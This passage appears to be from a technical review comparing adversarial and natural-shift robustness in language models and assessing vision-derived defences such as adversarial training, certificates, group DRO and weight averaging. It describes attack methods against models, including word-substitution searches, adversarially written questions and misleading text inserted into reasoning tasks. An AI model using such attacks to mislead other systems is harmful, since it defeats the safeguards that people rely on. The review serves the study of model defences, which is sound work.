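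ImageNet-R is the best counterexample to the claim that synthetic robustness doesn't transfer. One adversarially trained network gained on both measures, and combining DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods that alter training images, gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points. These results count against the ball theory, which excludes ImageNet-R as too distant. So does the lack of a clear benefit from adversarial training on ImageNetV2, where the photographs closely resemble the originals. The paintings in ImageNet-R keep an object's outline but lose its photographic texture, so networks that depend less on fine texture may do better on them. If so, transfer depends on which features a training method affects, and pixel distance predicts it poorly.

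### Training on questions that fool a model

The best-controlled text experiment concerns questions that people wrote to fool a model. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned online workers to three groups, all of which wrote five questions about each short Wikipedia passage for the same base pay. One group earned a bonus for each question that fooled BERT, another earned a bonus for each question that fooled ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model. The researchers then fine-tuned models on equal numbers of adversarial and ordinary questions about the same passages.

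Training on adversarial questions helped on other adversarial tests. RoBERTa scored 6 to 10 points higher on three earlier adversarial test sets after training on questions that had fooled BERT. The result mostly reversed on 12 ordinary question-answering datasets from other sources. BERT did significantly better on nine of them after training on ordinary questions than after training on adversarial ones, and by more than 10 points on six. On biomedical questions, for example, it gave exactly the right answer 35.1% of the time after ordinary training and 23.5% after adversarial training.

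The bonus seems to have distorted the mix of questions. BERT was probably good at dates, so workers who wanted to fool it avoided them. In development sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT. The workers trying to fool BERT also wrote more questions that required numerical reasoning. This may explain the main exception, a dataset called DROP. RoBERTa scored 38.1% on DROP after training on a random sample of the adversarial group's questions and 24.4% after training on the ordinary ones. DROP also contains only questions that models got wrong.

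The harm was smaller when the researchers added the adversarial questions to an existing training set instead of training on them alone. RoBERTa then scored slightly higher on the biomedical questions when the added questions were a random sample of the adversarial group's questions (45.7%) than when they were ordinary ones (43.1%).

Random assignment makes it likely that the way people wrote the questions caused these differences. However, the workers wrote new questions instead of perturbing existing ones, so the experiment doesn't show what training on typos or paraphrases would do. Kaushik and colleagues also cite their earlier work, in which training on texts that people had edited to change the correct answer improved accuracy on data from other sources. Yi and colleagues report that adversarial training also improved results on sentiment and sentence-pair tasks when the test text came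 from a different source. If that training also raised ordinary accuracy, this would probably explain part of the improvement.

### Four kinds of test

*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, by Gupta and colleagues, comes closer to a direct comparison because it covers natural shifts, contrast sets, automatic attacks and CheckList, a set of simple tests of skills such as handling negation. Results differed across the four. Models trained on the entailment dataset MNLI kept their accuracy on SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions. But the best accuracy on ANLI, whose items people wrote to mislead models, was only 50% to 66%, depending on the round. Sentiment classifiers did well on both kinds of test, with up to 95.7% accuracy on a contrast set of film reviews.

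High accuracy also did not guarantee basic skills. All 19 models trained to recognise duplicate questions scored above 89% on the standard test, yet one got only 51% of the CheckList items right.

None of this shows whether models that do better on one kind of test tend to do better on the others, because Gupta and colleagues did not correlate scores across models.

Their analysis of attacks shows why such a correlation would be hard to interpret. They counted an attack as successful only if it preserved the correct answer and got past a program trained to detect altered text. On GPT-2 XL, this reduced TextFooler's success rate on MNLI from 94.9% to 6%. The 6% overstates how well the defence works, because the detector was trained on TextFooler's edits and GPT-4, which judged whether the correct answer was preserved, was wrong in an estimated 10% to 20% of cases. But for three of the five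 attacks, about 40% of the edits changed the correct answer, and that many faulty items can hide or distort a real link with natural shift.

### Three regression lines

Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, measured the correlation between the two kinds of robustness. They found no correlation for Llama 2 7B, a negative one for Llama 2 13B and a positive one for Mixtral 8x7B. They tested adversarial robustness on PromptRobust and AdvGLUE++, an extension of AdvGLUE, and robustness to natural shift on 300 Flipkart product reviews and 100 medical cases.

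Each line describes a single model, and its points represent different ways of treating the input: leaving it unchanged, having the model clean it up in steps, or having the model rewrite it to resemble given examples. The cleaning method had two versions on the shifted datasets. The study therefore tests whether a treatment that helps a model with attacks also helps it with Flipkart reviews, which is a narrower question than whether models that are robust to attacks are also robust to natural shift.

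Each dataset had only three or four scores, which the researchers rescaled so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. This makes small differences look as large as big ones. Mixtral's accuracy on Flipkart ranged from 80.7% to 85.0%, and a score based on 300 reviews has a standard error of about two points, so the order of the treatments could be partly due to chance. The correlation they report is the slope of the line through the rescaled points, not a correlation coefficient.

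For Llama 2 13B, step-by-step cleaning lowered accuracy on PromptRobust from 77.4% to 58.3% but raised it on Flipkart from 75.7% to 80.5%. Yang and colleagues say that the drop on PromptRobust strongly affected their conclusion.

One entry for Llama 2 7B also looks like a misprint. The table lists its accuracy on the medical cases after rewriting as 60.0% but its recall as 16.0%, and the two are equal everywhere else in that table. If the true accuracy was 16.0%, the rescaled score for untreated inputs would be 0.82 instead of 0.16. If the regression also used 60.0%, correcting it could change the slope considerably.

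The rewriting caused problems because the models tended to make reviews sound more positive unless they were explicitly negative. The researchers also suspect that Flipkart reviews were not out-of-distribution for Mixtral. All three models are now old, and the results provide little evidence about them and even less about current models.

### A correlation across 121 models

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, August 2026) made a much larger comparison, testing 121 language models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5. Scores for adversarial robustness, based on AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++, correlated strongly with scores for out-of-distribution robustness (0.75, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 0.83).

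However, the out-of-distribution test is synthetic. It consists of texts from a sentiment dataset, either with typos added or rewritten in another style, such as Shakespearean or biblical English. The correlation is therefore between two kinds of perturbation and does not cover new topics or users.

It also doesn't hold ordinary accuracy fixed. The models range from 0.8 billion parameters to the leading commercial systems, and the better ones will tend to score higher on almost any test. If $r_{AO}$ is the correlation between the adversarial and out-of-distribution scores, and $r_{AC}$ and $r_{OC}$ are their correlations with ordinary accuracy, the correlation that remains at a fixed ordinary accuracy is

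$$\frac{r_{AO}-r_{AC}\,r_{OC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AC}^2)(1-r_{OC}^2)}}.$$

With $r_{AO}=0.75$, this is 0.61 if both other correlations are 0.6, but only 0.10 if both are 0.85. Deniz and colleagues don't report those two correlations. Their scores for avoiding hallucinations and for writing secure code have a correlation of 0.73, although these two skills have little to do with each other. This suggests that general ability explains much of both the 0.73 and the 0.75.

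A few failed models may have raised the correlation further. One model, trained to imitate the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, scored 2.6 on adversarial robustness, while its base model scored 56.9. The tasks have only two or three possible answers, so guessing would score far higher than 2.6. The model probably failed to give answers the scoring program could use, which would lower its scores on many tests at once. Among the 20 highest-ranked models, the correlation in the published scores is about 0.52, though correlations usually shrink when the models are more alike.

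### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive test would be to fine-tune many different models on the same data, such as appliance reviews, so that the in-distribution data for the last stage of training is known. Each model would then be evaluated on the same task with three sets of data: new appliance reviews, perturbed appliance reviews whose labels people have checked, and reviews from a naturally shifted distribution. The perturbed reviews should be the same for every model.

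The researchers would calculate each model's effective robustness on both the perturbed and the naturally shifted reviews, then correlate the two values across models. Effective robustness is the difference between a model's actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted from its score on ordinary reviews. Each calculation would need a separate set of ordinary reviews. If a model scored too high on a shared set by luck, both of its effective robustness values would be too low, and these errors would create a positive correlation where none exists.

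The experiment would need about 85 models to detect a true correlation of 0.3 with 80% probability, and versions of the same model hardly count as separate ones. It would also need large test sets. For a model with 90% accuracy, the standard error is 1.7 points with 300 reviews and 0.3 points with 10,000. Many of the differences in effective robustness that Taori and colleagues found on ImageNetV2 were no larger than two points, so 300 reviews would not be enough to detect differences of that size.

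It would also need several natural shifts. The video results suggest that robustness to typos should help when new customers write on their phones and make more typos, but there is less reason to expect a benefit when the subject changes from kettles to hotels. A single correlation averaged over both shifts could hide this difference.

Even a strong correlation would not show that training on perturbations helps with natural shift. Yi and colleagues found that pretraining on more text makes language models more robust to perturbations, and pretraining also helps with natural shift, so differences in pretraining alone could produce the correlation. Researchers could test for a causal effect by training pairs of models that differ only in whether their training data include perturbed reviews, and repeating this with several random starting points. To show that training on perturbations helps,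 it would have to raise both effective robustness and plain accuracy on the hotel reviews.

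## Which robustness methods from vision work for language models?

Larger and more varied pretraining has the best record in language models of the methods vision researchers use to make models robust. Adversarial training also carried over to text, though mostly as a way to raise ordinary accuracy. Robustness certificates work for short texts with a fixed set of possible answers. Methods designed for natural shift have helped only in particular cases. Researchers tested most of these methods on models with well under a billion parameters.

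### Adversarial training on images

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs that an attack has made as difficult as possible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner part finds the change $\delta$ in the permitted set $S$ that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower that loss. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a neural network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeats the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues in smaller steps, and if a pixel's change exceeds the limit, PGD reduces it to the limit. On CIFAR-10, the limit was a change of 8 on the 0-to-255 brightness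 scale, and the attack took seven steps of size 2.

The number of steps in the training attack matters. Networks trained on one-step attacks with a large limit on the size of the change learned to handle that attack but had no resistance to PGD, which takes several steps. PGD runs from 100,000 random starting points around the same image reached similar losses. This suggests, but does not prove, that PGD rarely misses a much more damaging change.

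The resulting CIFAR-10 network classified 45.8% of images correctly under a 20-step attack. On ordinary images it scored 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after normal training. Small networks had more trouble, and some gave every image the same label. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) reports that adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images by as much as 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet.

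### Adversarial training on embeddings

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, adapted the method to text by perturbing word embeddings. If $s$ is the list of all the embeddings in a text, the perturbation is

$$r = -\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_s \log p(y \mid s;\theta),$$

a step of length $\epsilon$ in the direction that makes the correct answer less probable. They rescaled the embeddings to a fixed average size, because the model could otherwise make the perturbation harmless by learning very large embeddings. They also tried virtual adversarial training, which penalises changes in the output instead of errors and can therefore use unlabelled text.

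Miyato and colleagues proposed the method only as a way to reduce overfitting, not as a defence against attackers, because no input text produces the perturbed embeddings. On film reviews, the method lowered an LSTM's error from 7.39% to 6.21%, and the virtual version lowered it to 5.91%. Random noise on the same labelled reviews lowered the error only to 7.20%.

The training also moved words with opposite meanings apart. "Bad" was the third-closest word to "good" in the original embeddings, and adversarial training moved it to 19th. But on a smaller dataset of short reviews, virtual adversarial training alone raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%. The researchers suspected that the penalty on unlabelled reviews had outweighed the loss on the few labelled ones.

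Three later methods applied the idea to pretrained models:

- FreeLB perturbs the embeddings in several steps and averages the parameter updates from all of them. The model thus trains on every intermediate perturbation at little extra cost.
- SMART, from Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, adds a penalty for the largest change in output that a small perturbation can cause. A second penalty limits how much the outputs change from one update to the next.
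- ALUM, from Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, uses a similar penalty during pretraining as well as fine-tuning.

The SMART penalty for $n$ training examples is

$$\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\tilde{x}_i-x_i\|\le\epsilon}\ \ell_s\big(f(\tilde{x}_i), f(x_i)\big),$$

where $x_i$ now stands for the embeddings of a text, $\ell_s$ measures the difference between two outputs, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty.

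The table compares scores on ordinary test data with and without adversarial training.

| Study | Model and data | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | Image network, CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 87.3 |
| Miyato and colleagues | LSTM, film reviews | 92.6 | 93.8 |
| Zhu and colleagues (FreeLB) | BERT-base, GLUE | 78.3 | 79.4 |
| Jiang and colleagues (SMART) | BERT-base, MNLI | 84.5 | 85.6 |
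| Liu and colleagues (ALUM) | BERT-base, MNLI | 85.0 | 85.8 |

For ALUM, the "without" figure comes from a BERT model trained for about as long as ALUM. This control matters because adversarial steps take longer. On SQuAD, ALUM scored 2.3 points higher than standard BERT, but longer ordinary training accounted for 1.1 of those points.

The adversarial penalty in SMART may also explain less of the method's improvement than it seems to. On RTE, a small entailment dataset, SMART raised BERT's accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2%. Without the penalty, accuracy still reached 70.8%, a difference of one item in the 277-item development set. On MNLI, however, the penalty accounted for 0.8 of the 1.1 points gained.

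### Why did accuracy rise for text and fall for images?

Liu and colleagues offer two hypotheses. First, earlier work had found the conflict between accuracy and robustness mostly in training on labelled data, whereas pretraining uses unlabelled text. Second, perturbed embeddings may resemble real inputs more closely than perturbed pixels do, so training on them teaches the model something useful.

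The size of the perturbations probably matters too. The CIFAR-10 networks had to give the same answer for every image within 8 brightness levels of the original. SMART and ALUM limited the change in each number of an embedding to 0.00001. These numbers are typically a few hundredths in BERT, so the perturbed embedding of "happy" stays far closer to "happy" than to any other word. Keeping the output steady over such a short distance restricts the model much less, so it should reduce accuracy less.

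This also casts doubt on Zhu and colleagues' claim that an attack on embeddings is strictly stronger than an attack on text because it can make changes that no text can. The claim is true only if the permitted region is large enough to contain the embeddings of substitute words.

The contrast between the two fields isn't absolute. Goodfellow and colleagues found in 2014 that adversarial training slightly improved accuracy on ordinary handwritten digits.

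### Did the models become more robust?

Jiang et al. and Liu et al. tested robustness on fixed datasets of difficult items. These tests show whether a model handles questions that misled earlier models, but not how it performs when someone runs a new search for its own weaknesses.

On ANLI, whose items people wrote to fool models, Liu and colleagues report that ALUM raised RoBERTa's test accuracy by 7.3 points, from 49.7% to 57.0%. The baseline is doubtful, because the SMART paper's table gives RoBERTa's test accuracy as 53.7%, a number that the ALUM paper lists as a development score. The 49.7% seems to cover only the test items whose writers contributed nothing to the training set. If so, the gain on the full test set is only 3.3 points.

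ALUM also helped on SQuAD passages with an added distracting sentence. BERT scored 56.2 on these passages after ordinary training for the same time and 60.4 with ALUM, while its score on standard SQuAD rose from 89.6 to 90.8. Most of this improvement looks like what any model with a better standard score would achieve, so it may not be a gain in effective robustness. RoBERTa-large scores about 94.6 on standard SQuAD and 72.3 with the distractors (the ALUM paper appears to have swapped two columns for this model). On a line through ordinarily trained BERT and RoBERTa-large, the 1.2-point gain on standard SQuAD accounts for 3 to 4 of the 4.2 extra points on the distractor passages. This baseline is very rough because it uses only two models.

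There is a little evidence on natural shift. SMART raised BERT's accuracy on MNLI by 1.1 points for familiar genres of text and 1.6 points for new ones. Jiang and colleagues take the larger gain on new genres as a sign that the method reduces the effect of domain shift, but with about 10,000 items in each set, the half-point difference between the gains could be chance.

For recent language models, the closest equivalent is NEFTune, from Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), which adds random noise to the embeddings during instruction tuning. It raised a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's win rate against an older OpenAI model from about 30% to 65%, with GPT-4 as the judge. This win rate measures the quality of answers to ordinary prompts rather than robustness. Researchers have used adversarial training on chat models mainly to make them refuse harmful requests under attack.

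Training cost is another obstacle. Zhang and colleagues consider it impractical to retrain all of a large model's parameters for each task, so developers usually train only a small number of them. It is unclear how much of the benefit found for BERT would remain if only those parameters were trained.

### Data augmentation

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples. AugMix alters an image in several ways, for example by rotating it or changing its contrast, and blends the results with the original. It also penalises the network if its outputs for the original and the blends differ. Mixup blends two different training images and their labels:

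$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

With $\lambda = 0.7$, a picture of a cat and one of a dog become a single blended image labeled "70% cat, 30% dog".

Although two sentences cannot be blended directly as two images can, their embeddings or hidden states can be. MixText mixes hidden states from two texts, and HiddenCut removes part of the hidden information during training, much as the image method CutOut blanks out a square of pixels. In a 2021 survey, Wang and colleagues credit methods of this kind with substantial gains in robustness, but note that it is often hard to tell how or why they work. The output penalty in AugMix resembles consistency training for prompt formats, which brought little benefit beyond training on varied formats alone.

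Adding typos to text or paraphrasing it is the more direct equivalent of rotating an image. The survey describes several translation systems that became more robust to spelling and grammar errors after training on text with artificial errors. This training helps most when the artificial errors resemble those in the text the system receives in use.

Random augmentation is much less effective against attacks that search for changes the model gets wrong. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) attacked film-review classifiers by choosing the most damaging combination of permitted synonyms. A normally trained model got 8% of the attacked reviews right, and one trained on random substitutions got 35%. A review with 100 replaceable words has so many variants that random sampling will rarely include the worst ones.

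Counterfactual edits deliberately change the correct answer, so they have no close equivalent among the standard image augmentations. Kaushik and colleagues found that training on the original and edited texts together made models less sensitive to spurious patterns. However, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that models trained on counterfactual SNLI data did not generalise better than models trained on the same amount of ordinary data. One reason may be that people who edit a text change only a few obvious words, so the model learns about those and little else.

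Whether augmentation works also depends on why the model fails. Wang and colleagues describe a study that fine-tuned models on a small number of difficult examples. Some failures soon disappeared, which suggests that the original training data had lacked such cases. Others persisted, and more examples of the same kind alone are unlikely to fix them.

### Certificates for images

A better attack might still succeed against any of these methods. A certificate rules this out for a stated set of changes. The most widely used certification method for large image classifiers is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

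Instead of classifying an image once, the program makes many copies, adds random Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If that answer gets a share $p$ of the votes, and $p$ is more than half, no change shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel differences. The proof works because a small change to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. Most of the new cloud overlaps with the old one, which limits how many votes can change.

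With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is 0.64. An attacker who spreads a change of this size evenly over the roughly 150,000 numbers in a typical ImageNet input changes each by about 0.0016 of the brightness range, less than half the smallest step in an 8-bit image. Cohen and colleagues obtained correct, certified answers for 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5. The program has to estimate $p$ from a sample, so they used 100,000 noisy copies of each image.

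### Certificates for words

Gaussian noise makes little sense for words, but a program can hide some of them at random. For example, a ten-word version of the kettle review might read "Boils fast, handle stays cool, and very happy with it." The classifier receives only two of these words at a time, and the final answer is a vote over all possible pairs.

If an attacker changes one word, the classifier's output cannot change for the 36 of the 45 pairs that do not contain it. The other 9 pairs make up a fifth of the votes, so no answer's share can move by more than 0.2. If there are two classes and "positive" has more than 0.7 of the votes, it will still have more than half after any change to one word, so the prediction is certified.

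In general, for a text of $n$ words of which the classifier receives $k$, changing $d$ words can move a vote share by at most

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

For two changed words in the example, $\Delta$ is 0.38 and "positive" needs more than 0.88 of the votes. For three, $\Delta$ is 0.53, so even a unanimous vote isn't enough. Showing fewer words makes $\Delta$ smaller but leaves the classifier with pairs such as "stays with", which don't show whether the customer is pleased.

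Certifying robustness by random masking is easier for longer texts, because a small fraction of their words can still reveal the topic. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng et al., 2021) certified more than half of the texts in a news dataset against any change to five words, but more than half of the texts in a dataset of short film reviews against changes to only two words.

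This certificate covers every replacement, including replacing "happy" with "miserable". If a replacement changes the correct answer, the certificate guarantees that the model is wrong on at least one of the two texts, because its prediction stays the same. The certificate also applies only when the number of words stays the same, so it doesn't cover insertions or deletions.

Jia and colleagues avoided the first problem by permitting only listed synonyms. For each word, they drew a box in embedding space around its permitted substitutes, then calculated the range of values each layer could produce from inputs in those boxes. If the score for "positive" stays above the score for "negative" throughout the final range, no combination of permitted synonyms can change the answer. Training with these ranges raised accuracy on film reviews under attack to 75%. The guarantee depends on the quality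 of the synonym list, and the ranges tend to widen with every layer, which makes the method hard to use on large models.

Prompted models can use the voting method on classification tasks. In self-denoising, the language model fills in the hidden words before classifying the completed text, which makes the votes more accurate.

### Why long answers are hard to certify

Voting works only when answers can match. If a customer asks how to descale a kettle and the program runs a model on 1,000 partly hidden versions of the question, it may get 1,000 differently worded replies, with no majority. Grouping the replies by meaning requires a judge, usually another language model, and the proof then covers only replies that the judge classifies as equivalent.

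Certifying an answer one token at a time doesn't help much either. If each token of a 200-token reply independently had a 99% chance of being certifiable, the chance that the whole reply was certifiable would be $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. Any uncertified token may also change everything after it, because the model chooses each token based on the text it has already written.

Hiding words also does more damage to an instruction than to a review. A review usually gives several hints of the customer's opinion, but "Do not use vinegar" loses its meaning if "not" is hidden. Certificates are therefore realistic for tasks such as filtering reviews or routing support requests, and possibly for multiple-choice questions, but not for essays or advice.

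### Group DRO and invariant risk minimisation

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) is meant for natural shift. The developer divides the training data into groups $g$ and minimises the loss of the worst one:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_g}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

Suppose a classifier gets 95% of ordinary reviews right but only 30% of complaints that mention a gift. If such complaints make up 5% of the data, average accuracy is still about 92%, and ordinary training puts little weight on them. Group DRO gives them more weight until the classifier does worse on another group. In vision, this helped classify birds on unusual backgrounds, such as waterbirds on land.

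In the WILDS benchmark, group DRO helped on one text task but not on another. The first task is to detect toxic comments, with groups based on which identities a comment mentions. Group DRO raised accuracy for the worst group from 56% to 70% and lowered average accuracy by about two points. The second task uses Amazon reviews, and the test reviewers do not appear in the training data. Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile was 53.3% with group DRO and 53.8% without it. The method can help a group that the developer has identified in the training data, but it seems to offer little for unknown future groups.

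Several variants don't need group labels. One of these variants, according to Wang and colleagues, trains the model twice and gives more weight the second time to examples that had a high loss the first time. This can also give more weight to mislabelled reviews, since they have high losses.

Group DRO has helped choose pretraining data for larger models. In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) used it on a 280-million-parameter model to decide how much of each kind of text to include. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting mixture scored 6.5 points higher on average than one trained on the default mixture. This score measures general performance rather than robustness to a particular shift.

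Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features whose relation to the correct answer is the same in every training environment. If 90% of reviews mentioning a gift are positive in one year and 60% in the next, the best weight for "gift" differs between the two years, so IRM penalises the model for relying on that word. The model can still rely on "happy" if the best weight for that word is the same in both years.

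IRM worked well on a toy image task in which a digit's colour was a misleading cue, but its results on text have been weak. Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) tested it on entailment, starting with artificial data and biases and moving to increasingly realistic ones. In realistic conditions, it was only slightly better than ordinary training, and its results varied with the random starting point, the amount of data and the strength of the bias. On the WILDS Amazon reviews, it scored 52.4%, slightly below ordinary training. Web text also isn't divided into environments in which only the spurious cues vary, so it is hard to see how a developer would apply IRM to pretraining.

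### Weight averaging

Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raises its accuracy there but weakens its advantage on shifted images. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models*, reduced this loss by averaging the parameters of the model before and after fine-tuning:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}.$$

Averaging the parameters of two models raised accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet by 4 to 6 percentage points over earlier methods, and it also raised accuracy on ImageNet itself. The average is a single model, so running it takes no more compute than running either original. The method works only if the two sets of parameters are closely related, usually because one model was fine-tuned from the other.

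A follow-up paper, *Model Soups* (2022), averaged the weights of several fine-tuned versions of the same model. It also tested this method with BERT and T5 on four GLUE tasks, where the gains were smaller than on images. Those tests measured ordinary accuracy, not accuracy under shift.

There is better evidence for large language models on a related problem. Kumar and Mishra describe an "alignment tax", in which training a model to follow human preferences may reduce its performance on other data. Lin and colleagues (2024) compared ways to limit this loss and got the best trade-off by averaging the parameters from before and after preference training. This suggests that averaging can preserve abilities that fine-tuning would weaken, but it doesn't show whether averaging also reduces sensitivity to typos or new users.

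### Pretraining and scale

More varied pretraining data gave image classifiers their largest gains in robustness to natural shift, and pretraining had a similar effect on text classifiers. Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps models learn from the few training examples that contradict a spurious pattern. For example, if only 2% of the reviews that mention a gift are complaints, a pretrained model may learn from them that "gift" doesn't reliably predict a positive review, while a model trained from scratch ignores them. They cite a 2020 study by Tu and colleagues, which found that larger models, more fine-tuning data and longer fine-tuning also helped.

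Increasing model size alone helps less against deliberate attacks. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked Pythia and Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on tasks such as classifying film reviews and detecting spam. Without special training, larger models were not consistently more robust. When trained on adversarial examples, larger models needed fewer of them to become robust, but each example took more computation.

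Giving the attack more computation steadily raised its success rate, even against adversarially trained models. Attackers currently gain more from more computation than defenders do, but Howe and colleagues think this may reverse for sufficiently large models. Mądry and colleagues had found a similar benefit of size in vision, where only large networks could learn from strong attacks.

In *Brittlebench*, larger models from the same family usually lost less accuracy to typos. That is compatible with Howe and colleagues' result because the typos were random, whereas Howe and colleagues searched for text that would cause an error.

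Longer reasoning may help more against attacks than against typos. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues let OpenAI's o1 models reason for longer on tasks that included arithmetic problems with misleading text (*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, 2025). The attack's success rate often fell towards zero, with important exceptions. A model that works through a sum step by step can notice that an inserted answer is wrong, but it has no similar way to recover a number that a typo has changed.

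The table gives a verdict on each method for current language models.

| Method | Record on images | Record on text | Verdict for current language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Resists small changes, often at a large cost in accuracy | Raises accuracy by about a point; limited evidence of robustness | Promising against known attacks, unproven for rewording |
| Data augmentation | Helps with corruptions and some natural shifts | Helps with errors like those in training; mixed results for counterfactual edits | Worth using when the likely changes are known |
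| Certificates | Guarantees for very small changes | Guarantees for a few changed words | Usable for classification, not for long answers |
| Group DRO | Helps with known groups | Helps with known groups, not with new Amazon reviewers | Useful for known groups and for choosing pretraining data |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Works on toy tasks | Little or no gain on realistic data | Not worth the effort so far |
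| Weight averaging | Preserves robustness during fine-tuning | Small gains in accuracy; limits losses from preference training | Cheap and worth trying, but little tested under shift |
| Larger, more varied pretraining | Largest gains under natural shift | Clear gains under natural shift; no reliable protection from attacks | The best general method, but too expensive for most users |
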